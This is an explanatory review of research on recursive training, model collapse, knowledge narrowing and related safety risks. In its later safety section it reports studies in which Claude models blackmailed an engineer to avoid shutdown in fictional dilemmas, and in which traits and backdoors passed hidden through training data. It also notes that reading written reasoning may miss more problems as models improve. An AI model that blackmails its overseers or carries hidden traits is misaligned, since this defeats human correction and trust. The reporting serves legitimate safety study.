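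### Have models in use become worse?

The models people use show no sign of the collapse seen in closed-loop experiments, where perplexity doubled or answers became incoherent within about ten generations. Users would notice such a decline at once. Instead, models have kept improving on the science questions in Li's comparison and in mathematics.

These gains are weak evidence about the tail, because training on checked solutions can improve reasoning while other abilities stay the same or decline. Benchmark scores can also rise because test questions have leaked onto the web and entered the training data. *Gaperon* reports that the classifiers that make training most efficient also rank benchmark-like text highest, which makes them more likely to select leaked questions.

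Li's test of obscure facts suits the question better, because it measures the kind of knowledge that recursive training should remove first. Recall among models of a given size stayed about the same from 2023 to 2026. It should have fallen if machine-written text on the web had seriously damaged factual memory.

But the line could be flat because a loss and a gain cancelled out, since developers also improved their data and trained on more of it in those years. Most of Li's questions concern things like founding dates, which older web pages state as well as new ones do, so models would still learn the answers from human text already in the archives. On the hardest questions, most models did so poorly to begin with that their scores had little room to fall.

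These models were also trained on less machine text than future ones will be. In Bestvater and colleagues' sample of .com pages, the share flagged as machine-written rose from 4.7% in the second half of 2024 to 6.6% a year later and 9.35% in 2026. Stable recall so far is therefore reassuring about mild contamination, but it is weaker evidence about a web on which most new text is machine-written.

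Other losses, such as a loss of variety in a model's answers, would not appear on any of these tests. Most benchmarks use questions with one correct answer and score each response separately. Suppose ten novels are equally good answers to a request for a recommendation. A model that names all ten equally often would get the same score as one that always names the same novel. To see the difference, a researcher has to repeat the request many times and count the different answers.

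If newer models turn out to produce less varied text, it will be hard to tell whether machine-written training data is the cause. Preference alignment also pushes a model toward a few favored kinds of response, and it would do so even if people had written every page on the web. Diyi Yang, who studies language processing at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that little research exists on how collapse affects diversity, partly because the training process and intermediate versions of large models are often not public.

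Researchers could separate the causes by training two models in the same way, one on a recent crawl and the other on the same crawl with the machine-written pages replaced by human ones, and comparing what each retains. Myakala and colleagues tried something similar on a tiny scale. They mixed statements of eight invented facts into a collection in which 70% of the text was synthetic, fine-tuned a small model on it, and removed the most suspicious parts in stages. The model recalled seven or eight of the facts before they removed anything, so there was no damage to repair. When they removed 75% of the collection, the filter began to delete the facts, and recall fell to five or six. The researchers attribute the lack of damage to their design, in which the model saw each fact often enough to memorize it despite the synthetic text.

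Gal sees collapse as something for developers to watch, not as an imminent disaster. The record of models in use supports that view for severe collapse of the kind produced in the OPT-125m experiment. It does not show whether those models are slowly losing rare facts, views and ways of writing.

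## Would losing contact with original human sources narrow what models and people know?

Researchers can easily test whether a model still knows a founding year, because the answer is either right or wrong. It is harder to test what a model retains from original human sources that interpret something, such as scriptural commentaries, court judgments, book reviews and witness testimony. Models trained on their own output lose rare material first, including interpretations that few people share, and no verifier can prevent this loss. A model can also retain a conclusion after losing the reasons for it.

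Suppose a hundred scholars have written commentaries on an ambiguous line in an old poem. Eighty think the speaker is mourning a brother, 15 a friend, and 5 the speaker's own youth. A model that always gives the most common reading answers "a brother" every time. An editor then compiles a reference work from the model's answers, and it gives only that reading and doesn't mention that a fifth of the scholars disagreed. If the model instead gave each reading as often as the scholars do, an editor who asked 20 times would still have a 36% chance of never seeing the rarest one.

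Suppose other writers then publish 900 articles based on the reference work. Of the 1,000 texts about the line, 98% now favor the brother and 0.5% favor the speaker's youth. All the original commentaries still exist, but the next model learns from a collection that looks almost unanimous.

The number of supporters is also a poor guide to which reading is best. Perhaps 70 of the 80 scholars copied their reading from one early edition, while the 5 dissenters had noticed a different verb in an older manuscript. A summary that lists all three readings with accurate percentages but omits the verb leaves readers without the evidence they need to reopen the question.

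This kind of loss has happened before. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) mentions Basilides, an early Christian teacher whose views we know only from texts that denounce and sometimes misrepresent them.

### Measuring the variety of models' claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims models make about the same subject. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics. Most topics were historical events and public figures from 12 countries. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and another program grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

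If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, the diversity score is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

When K different claims are equally common, the score is K. For the invented poem, the scholars' readings score about 1.8 and the reference work scores 1. As a sample grows, new claims keep appearing for longer if its source is diverse, so the researchers trimmed the samples until each covered the same estimated share of what its source could produce.

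Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, except in the Qwen family. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, at least 18.7% more. Compared with medium-sized models, small models scored about 219 points higher and large models about 186 points lower.

The rise over time is good evidence against the idea that each new model is narrower than the last. But the score does not measure accuracy, so a model that invents a different founding year in every answer scores higher than one that always gives the right year. Such errors may explain part of the small models' lead, although Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models repeat themselves because they memorize more. The researchers also chose only topics with reasonably developed English Wikipedia articles, so the results are weak evidence about obscure subjects.

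One study compared models' claims about eight countries with the English Wikipedia and the Wikipedia in each country's local language. The claims matched the English version better for five countries and the local version better for none, counting only statistically significant differences. The prompts were in English, which probably contributed to this result, but many users also ask about other countries in English.

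### Which topics gain prominence

A total score does not show which views disappear. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked at individual topics in eight families of open models. They compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions that had also gone through post-training, which includes instruction tuning and preference alignment. Each model answered 64 versions of a question about the best way to deal with climate change, and answered each version 50 times. The researchers sorted the solutions the models mentioned into 48 topics.

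Post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often, and social and political approaches and alternative economic systems less often. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times the odds for the smaller base models. The paper describes the topic as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but odds are not probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 83%, or about eight times as often.

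Questions about poverty and homelessness gave similar results. Large post-trained models had 27 times the odds of mentioning universal basic income, but only about 1/22 the odds of mentioning landlord reform.

Many of the prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in a single sentence, so naming one popular option was reasonable. The same models might list many more if asked for a range. When the researchers had four newer models brainstorm before answering, some of the neglected topics returned, but alternative economic systems remained rare. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, stayed closer to the base models.

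These results are compatible with the rising scores that Wright and colleagues found, because post-training can narrow every model even while each new release is broader than the last. This narrowing happens without recursive training, but recursive training on the models' answers could pass it on to later models, even if developers mixed several models' output as Hodel and West did.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

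Peterson built a simulation to study when people would look beyond what a chatbot tells them. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people choose whether to draw a sample from the whole curve, draw a cheaper AI-assisted sample, or do nothing. AI-assisted samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle.

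In the simulation, public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples. People earn more when their sample moves this curve closer to the truth, and they use the rewards from earlier rounds to judge which source is worth its price. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that current public knowledge covers everything there is to know. The range of AI-assisted samples then narrows too.

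Peterson measures the gap between the true curve p and the public curve q with the Hellinger distance H, where

H² = 1 − ∫√(p(x)q(x)) dx.

The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. After nine generations, it was 0.09 when both sources cost the same, 0.22 when the AI-assisted source was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Peterson reports that the 20% discount left public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth, which fits these figures allowing for rounding. Peterson reports 3.2 times for the 50% discount, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

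The result depends heavily on how much the AI-assisted source leaves out. Suppose it keeps a share s of the true curve and everyone uses it. Inside the limits, q is then p/s, so the integral equals √s and H = √(1 − √s). For an ordinary bell curve, this gives:

| Limits of the AI-assisted source | Share of knowledge left out | Distance from the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations | 5% | 0.15 |
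| 0.75 standard deviations | 45% | 0.51 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 80% | 0.75 |

In Peterson's default setting, the AI source omits nearly half of what there is to know. When the source was instead cut off at two standard deviations from the mean, the simulations showed very little harm.

Public knowledge would lose part of its tails and then stay stable if no new generations arrived, but the losses compound when they do, because each generation starts from the narrower range left by the last. If everyone relied on the AI-assisted source, the standard deviation of public knowledge would fall to about 42% of its original value before the next generation started.

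Peterson calls the curve "simply a metaphor", and the numbers come from settings he chose, not from measurements of real people. The simulation also assumes that AI never contributes anything from outside the middle of the curve. Recent AI proofs of open conjectures contradict this assumption for mathematics.

The damage is smaller when people quickly notice that the full source is worth more, which they can do in the simulation because it rewards them for getting closer to the truth. A scholar who recovers a neglected reading of a poem gets no such reward, and neither do the colleagues who might have followed, so this kind of self-correction is probably weakest for interpretive sources.

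### Whether people keep learning

In Peterson's model, people mainly decide where to get their knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask how much effort people will still put into learning. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*, an appraisal of their model, gives the example of a physician working through a difficult diagnosis. The effort helps the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. An AI system that supplies the diagnosis removes much of the physician's reason to make the effort, so medicine loses that contribution.

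Let Xₜ be the precision of general knowledge in generation t, meaning how accurately the community understands the world. Let E be the information that this generation's effort adds, and Σ² the rate at which the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Then

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + E) + Σ².

When X is small, keeping it steady requires E to be about Σ²X². But people also put in less effort when X is small, because details about a particular case are of little use without general knowledge. Their effort is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%.

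Suppose general knowledge falls by half from an already low level, which reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter of what it was. Knowledge then recovers if ε is below 4 and keeps shrinking if ε is above 4. For example, actual effort falls only to a half when ε is 2, which is more than enough, but to an eighth when ε is 6, which is too little.

Above that line, general knowledge can shrink to nothing if it starts too low, and it is certain to do so if AI is accurate enough. Below it, accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but does not start a self-sustaining collapse. In both cases, people are best off with AI of intermediate accuracy, and better ways of sharing human knowledge always help.

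An elasticity above 4 means that effort responds very strongly, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that rules such as minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries of the model for often omitting the elasticity condition. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in each generation of the model are identical and that generations never overlap. Real communities include older people who teach younger ones and people who enjoy learning for its own sake. The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. In an extension where synthetic data adds some, knowledge still falls but does not reach zero.

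*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which AI learns from people's beliefs and people learn from AI. In this model, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions. Separate systems trained on local or specialized data do improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

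### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a good place to look for these effects because volunteers write it and many of them begin as readers. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The foundation blamed the drop on generative AI and AI search summaries.

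*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) supports part of that explanation. It found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above ordinary search results, caused a substantial relative fall in search traffic to the English Wikipedia. Earlier evidence was weaker. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight decline in views of some scientific categories in late 2024 but did not determine the cause. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that they "loosely suggest" a decrease after ChatGPT's release.

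The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. A loss of volunteers would matter more for future knowledge than the lost page views, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 2,206 popular, recently created articles, then compared the articles it could imitate well with those it could not.

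After ChatGPT's release, activity hardly changed on articles up to six months old that GPT-3.5 could imitate, but it rose on the others. Mainly because of that rise, the articles GPT-3.5 could imitate lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month in relative terms, but that result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so many of the others may have covered later events, and public interest in the news could account for some of the difference.

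The evidence is stronger for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found that activity there fell as programmers turned to AI for help.

### AI words in human writing and speech

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for AI's influence on word choice in 2.5 million scientific papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became markedly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore", and 199 became less frequent, including "good". Another 71, such as "delve", rose and then fell in frequency. The trend in the overall variety of words did not change significantly.

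Spontaneous speech is better evidence than scientific writing that people have absorbed these words, because a scientist may have pasted them from a chatbot. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 737,083 hours of largely unscripted podcasts. It estimated how often speakers would have used each word without ChatGPT by tracking other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. It later fell to 15% below the expected level, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

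Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller effect in 22.1 million words from podcasts. Words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms did not change significantly overall. But only 5 of the 20 words rose significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the changes.

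Yakura and colleagues also tested cause and effect. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment shows that a chatbot can influence word choice for at least a few minutes, but not that people's ideas become more alike, since someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" has lost no knowledge.

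Evidence on whether AI narrows the range of scientific ideas is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers and found that adopting AI reduced the range of topics studied by 4.63% and scientists' engagement with one another by 22%. Its data covers several eras of AI, so the result is not specific to language models. Bekkerman and colleagues found no change in topic variety in physics or mathematics, and computer science had been narrowing since well before ChatGPT. An apparent narrowing in biomedical papers after 2022 came largely from standard passages about licensing and authors' roles, and mostly disappeared when the researchers filtered out 105 common phrases.

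### Access to the originals

A text can survive after people lose interest in it. The works of Aristarchus, who placed the sun at the center of the universe in the third century BCE, suffered from neglect when scribes had to copy books by hand. An unpopular commentary has a much better chance of surviving today because a digital copy costs almost nothing to keep. But Peterson argues that archived information is useless in practice if everyone thinks looking it up takes too much effort or isn't worthwhile.

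People may go back to neglected sources if those sources become valuable enough. Peterson's simulation supports this when people learn quickly. Anthropic's book purchases also show that AI developers will pay for human writing, though not necessarily for minority readings.

Retrieval also helps. When Wright and colleagues gave models search results to read, diversity scores rose by about 657 points from an average of 940. The benefit was greater for countries whose search results were more varied (r = 0.73). Topics about the United States were among those that gained most, but the researchers searched from the US, which may have disadvantaged other countries. They warn that the benefit could disappear if machine-written text dominates search results. Web pages already seem to be growing more alike in meaning.

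People who get an answer from a model may not visit the sources it drew on. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* cites a two-week field experiment with 1,000 people in which Google's summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results.

The best evidence that AI can widen people's reading comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 246 million visits to papers on the preprint site arXiv. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing, visitors from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate relative to visitors from Google, and they also opened newer and less-cited work. Separately, scientists who began writing with AI became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about 0.4 years newer and slightly less cited on average.

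Kusumegi and colleagues caution that they have not established cause and effect, partly because scientists choose whether to use AI. Citing newer sources also doesn't help readers find forgotten older work, such as a century-old commentary. Some AI-assisted citations are to papers that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that when these citations named real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real citations. Invented references therefore give extra credit to people who are already prominent.

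AI can also help more people contribute original work in English. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers after adopting AI, compared with 24% to 46% more for scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

None of these studies tested whether AI leads people to archives or foreign-language texts they would otherwise have missed. Cheap translation makes this plausible, but the models' bias toward English-language accounts makes it less likely. Someone who asks about a foreign event in English may never learn that local historians describe it differently, and so may never ask for a translation of their work.

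## Could recursive drift make AI systems unsafe?

Recursive drift makes a model unsafe when people rely on it for something serious and it fails in a way they do not notice in time. Duller prose makes a model a worse product but does not injure anyone. Partial collapse can be more dangerous than complete collapse because it is harder to notice. Nobody would take medical advice from a model that answers with obvious nonsense, but a fluent model that is right about common diseases and wrong about a rare one could keep its users' trust for years.

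Recursive training could make AI systems unsafe by removing rare but serious cases from the training data, strengthening biases, passing on traits that nobody can see in the data, or leaving developers without human judgments to check a model's values against. Laboratory experiments provide some evidence for each of these risks, but none of the studies below traces an injury to a real person to recursive training.

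### Rare diseases that vanish from the records

If a dangerous condition affects one patient in 1,000, a model that misses every case is still right about that condition for 99.9% of patients, so its average score hardly changes.

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when medical models are trained on records generated by earlier models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on real documents, including 216,307 radiology reports and 790 other clinical notes. They then used it to generate synthetic documents and trained the next model only on those. Every generation started from the original pretrained model.

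By the fourth synthetic generation, the sampled radiology reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. They mostly kept the most common findings, which were pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. Their vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. In the other clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222, and perplexity on real notes rose from 17 to 787.

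The reports got worse without becoming more cautious. The rate of false reassurance, in which a model issues a reassuring report and misses a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40%. In a blinded evaluation, physicians found the documents clinically useless after two generations.

Simple measures of variety could have hidden the problem. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled, but much of the growth was irrelevant words. The terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became 78.5% less common.

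One objection is that no hospital trains a model only on its own output. Real records accumulate, and a physician who has examined the patient can correct a draft. He et al. found that generating more synthetic text did not prevent the damage, but that mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved diversity.

A small calculation shows how much the physician's corrections matter. Let r be the share of true cases of a condition that the records mention. Suppose each new model drops 30% of the mentions in its training records, and physicians then restore a share c of everything missing. The next set of records mentions

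r′ = 0.7r + c(1 − 0.7r).

If physicians make no corrections, mentions fall to 17% of true cases after five generations and eventually to zero. If they restore a tenth of the missing mentions, the records settle at 27%, and if they restore half, at 77%. Their corrections add fresh human data, so the model isn't trained only on its own output. But physicians who come to trust the drafts may check them less carefully and so restore a smaller share of what is missing.

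Machine-written drafts are already entering medical records. According to a figure cited by He et al., 31.5% of US hospitals had put generative AI into clinical workflows by 2024. Later models could plausibly learn from these drafts to overlook rare diseases, but the experiment by He et al. demonstrates this only for a training loop without physicians or real data.

### Biases that grow

A slight preference for the typical case is enough to strengthen a stereotype. Suppose 80% of a model's training sentences about a nurse continue with "she" and the rest with "he". If each model learns these proportions perfectly but generates the next model's training text at a temperature of 0.9, the share with "she" rises to 91% after five generations.

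In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) looked for this effect in short professional biographies. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions, then for five more rounds on biographies it had written itself. In one version, the model continued each real biography from its first 30 tokens. In the other, it wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones. Each round of training either continued from the previous round's weights or restarted from an earlier model.

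To measure bias, the researchers had the model read real biographies and choose between the correct profession and one alternative, such as nurse or physician. Let dᵢ be the percentage of men's biographies in profession i that the model got right, minus the percentage for women. The equal-opportunity gap is

√((d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₈²)/28).

A gap of zero means the model recognizes men and women equally well in every profession. As a control, the researchers kept training another copy on the human biographies alone.

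| Further rounds | Human text only | Completions, inherited weights | New biographies, inherited weights | Completions, restarted | New biographies, restarted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
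| 5 | – | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

All 20 gaps after synthetic training are larger than any gap in the control, so extra training on biographies does not by itself explain the increase. The direction often matched familiar stereotypes. With completions and inherited weights, the model's advantage in recognizing female over male nurses grew from 9 percentage points to 43, and its advantage in recognizing male over female attorneys grew from 21 to 49. Results for single professions are noisy, though. For people who work as models, a 21-point advantage for women became a 24-point advantage for men in a single round.

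Proskurina and colleagues call this fairness collapse and argue that it appears before the usual signs of model collapse. The first round supports their claim, because the gap for completions with inherited weights rose while accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test stayed at about 42%. Later rounds are harder to interpret. MMLU accuracy in that version fell to 32% by the fifth round, but most of the fall probably came from training only on biographies, since the control had dropped to 35% after four further rounds. The researchers also cite improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so it could have improved because that text became more predictable.

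The version with new biographies and inherited weights ended with a gap of 13.45, close to where it started. By then its MMLU accuracy was below 25%, about the same as guessing. A model that does badly for everyone can have a small gap, so a small gap alone is not proof of fairness.

This is good evidence of an effect, but only in one small model, on one dataset and for one kind of bias, and the researchers report no repeated runs. Developers have standard tests for gender bias and can balance their data, which makes this damage easier to catch than the loss of a rare diagnosis. It would become a safety problem if, for example, an employer screened applicants with such a model without running those tests.

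### Traits that nobody can see in the data

Training on another model's output can pass on traits that a filter cannot detect. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student model on the remaining lists. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but did not receive the instruction. It still often named the owl when asked for its favorite animal.

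The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When training could change every parameter, the student named cats 3% of the time. It named them 87% of the time with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute and allows changes in only a few directions.

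In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded from results like this that the effect depends on LoRA, but Feng and colleagues found that it does not. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting point also strengthen the transfer, as does using more distinct examples. Full fine-tuning needs orders of magnitude more data than a very restricted LoRA, but developers who train on billions of synthetic tokens may have that much.

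Nief and colleagues also trained a student model on a preference for wolves, under a short instruction that introduced it as ChatGPT. Under that instruction, 98% of its answers to preference questions mentioned wolves. Under the default instruction for Qwen models, fewer than 1% did. A safety tester who used only the default instruction would have concluded that the student had not picked up the preference.

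#### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which a simplified version makes clear. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. For some unrelated input, let J be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

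ηJᵀJd,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is the product of the two, dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|², which is never negative. A student that imitates the teacher on any subject therefore moves toward the teacher's parameters, or at worst sideways, and may acquire the trait on the way. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different too, and nothing guarantees any overlap.

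Most experiments support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for three animals between an OLMo model and a Qwen model through number lists, and found no transfer in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, scored higher than its control's 26.6% but far below the teacher. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

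In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models and found that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They counted the runs in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the typical gain in those runs only, so it overstates the average effect across all runs.

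| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences may pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a related method in which a teacher model answers everyday questions and a filter removes answers that hint at its preference. Student models from other families still acquired the preference. In follow-up work, people and language models could often identify subtle traces of it in the filtered answers, so the preference may have spread because the filter missed them, not through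 a hidden signal.

*Beyond Owls* extends the finding from a harmless fondness for owls to more serious traits, including skills and backdoors (behaviors that appear only when a particular trigger is present). But in all these experiments, researchers deliberately put the trait into the teacher and studied a single step from teacher to student. For recursive drift to cause harm this way, a dangerous trait would have to arise by itself, go unnoticed in the teacher and keep passing to its successors.

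The risk is greatest when a company trains new versions of a model on the output of older versions with the same pretrained weights. Text from other companies' models, scattered over the web, poses much less risk. A developer can remove most of the risk by choosing a teacher with a different base model, though this makes the pipeline less convenient.

### When models write the lessons and the tests

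Developers now use models to write training data, grade responses and design tests of a finished model's behavior. If the same model or closely related models do all three tasks, an error can pass every check.

Suppose a model treats hiding bad news from a patient as kind. It writes training conversations in which an assistant does this, and the grader gives them high marks for kindness. The final test measures the new model's kindness by the same standard, so every score goes up while the behavior gets worse.

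A modest amount of human checking could reveal the shared error. Further checks with the same blind spot would miss it, and a proof checker cannot verify that an answer is kind. If 1% of the accepted responses contain the error, a person who reads 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the reader has to recognize the error, and someone who has absorbed the same standard from chatbots may not.

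Anthropic's work contains a small example of a shared blind spot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They had Claude write thousands of similar scenes and kept the ones in which the assistant behaved well. When a separately instructed language model selected the scenes, the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Selection by the preference model that Anthropic used to score responses during training worked even less well. The researchers believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at judging how to behave in such situations.

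The rest of the study is among the best evidence that machine-written data can improve a model's values. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on machine-written fictional stories about AIs that behave well and machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem. Training the same model on them cut its misbehavior in the dilemmas to about 1%.

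Human writing may also have contributed to the original problem. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training left gaps, the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, and that many of these came from human science fiction about rogue AIs.

But this loop included information from outside the model. In the advice experiment, Claude revised each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without this one step, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of 1%. The constitution served as an outside reference, much like the original web page when a model rephrases it.

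Training directly on scenes that resembled the test lowered the measured rate of misbehavior but did not improve behavior in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. The audits were automated and could share blind spots with the models they examined. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss.

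AI systems can also design the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. They cite an argument that automated research is more dangerous where no such benchmark exists, because people may then misjudge the results and miss errors.

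In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is more cautious about how far such training reaches. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also expects that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems over time. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore wants to monitor the activity inside the network directly, which would help here because it does not rely entirely on what one model writes about another.

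A shared error that spreads through data, grading and tests is a plausible danger but has not been observed. The preference model's failure shows that one of these checks can miss the same errors as the model. The researchers found this failure because they also had other checks.

### How serious is the danger?

Both Yarin Gal and Schaeffer's group consider the overall risk manageable. Developers keep their human data and filter what they add. They also have a commercial reason to prevent drift, because a company that released a visibly worse model would lose customers. Such a company could go back to an earlier model or dataset.

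This argument is convincing for general decline but weaker for the harms in this section, because it assumes that developers measure the right thing. If a dangerous error rose from one answer in 10,000 to three, a test with 1,000 questions would most likely show no errors before or after. But a service that answers a million such questions a day would go from 100 dangerous answers a day to 300. Early decline can also look like progress, as it did for three generations in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

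The commercial argument also works best for failures customers notice. A programmer soon finds out that code does not run, but a patient whose scan report omits a nodule may not learn of it for years, and a rejected job applicant may never learn why.

Hodel and West are more worried, mainly because so many people depend on a few similar models. They compare this to planting a single crop, which helped potato blight cause famine in Ireland in the 1840s, and to the large banks whose similar behavior contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. When they extended one experiment to 20 rounds, the optimal number of models kept growing. Their experiments measured perplexity, not harm, so the comparison with famine is an analogy. But their point applies directly to safety, because a second opinion from another company's model is of little use if both models learned from the same web pages and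 lack information about the same disease.

Clean data may also become harder to collect. Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2024 that training new models could become increasingly difficult for anyone without web data from before language models spread, or direct access to human writing on a large scale. Old archives also lack information about diseases that first appeared last year and drug side effects that doctors are only now discovering.

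The best time to separate human from machine writing in records like these is when someone creates them. He and colleagues want medical AI developers to track where data comes from and to keep authentic clinical records in every round of retraining. A hospital can separate the two with little extra work by saving the physician's corrections alongside the machine's draft. If it stores only the final text, it will have to guess later which words came from a person who had seen the patient.
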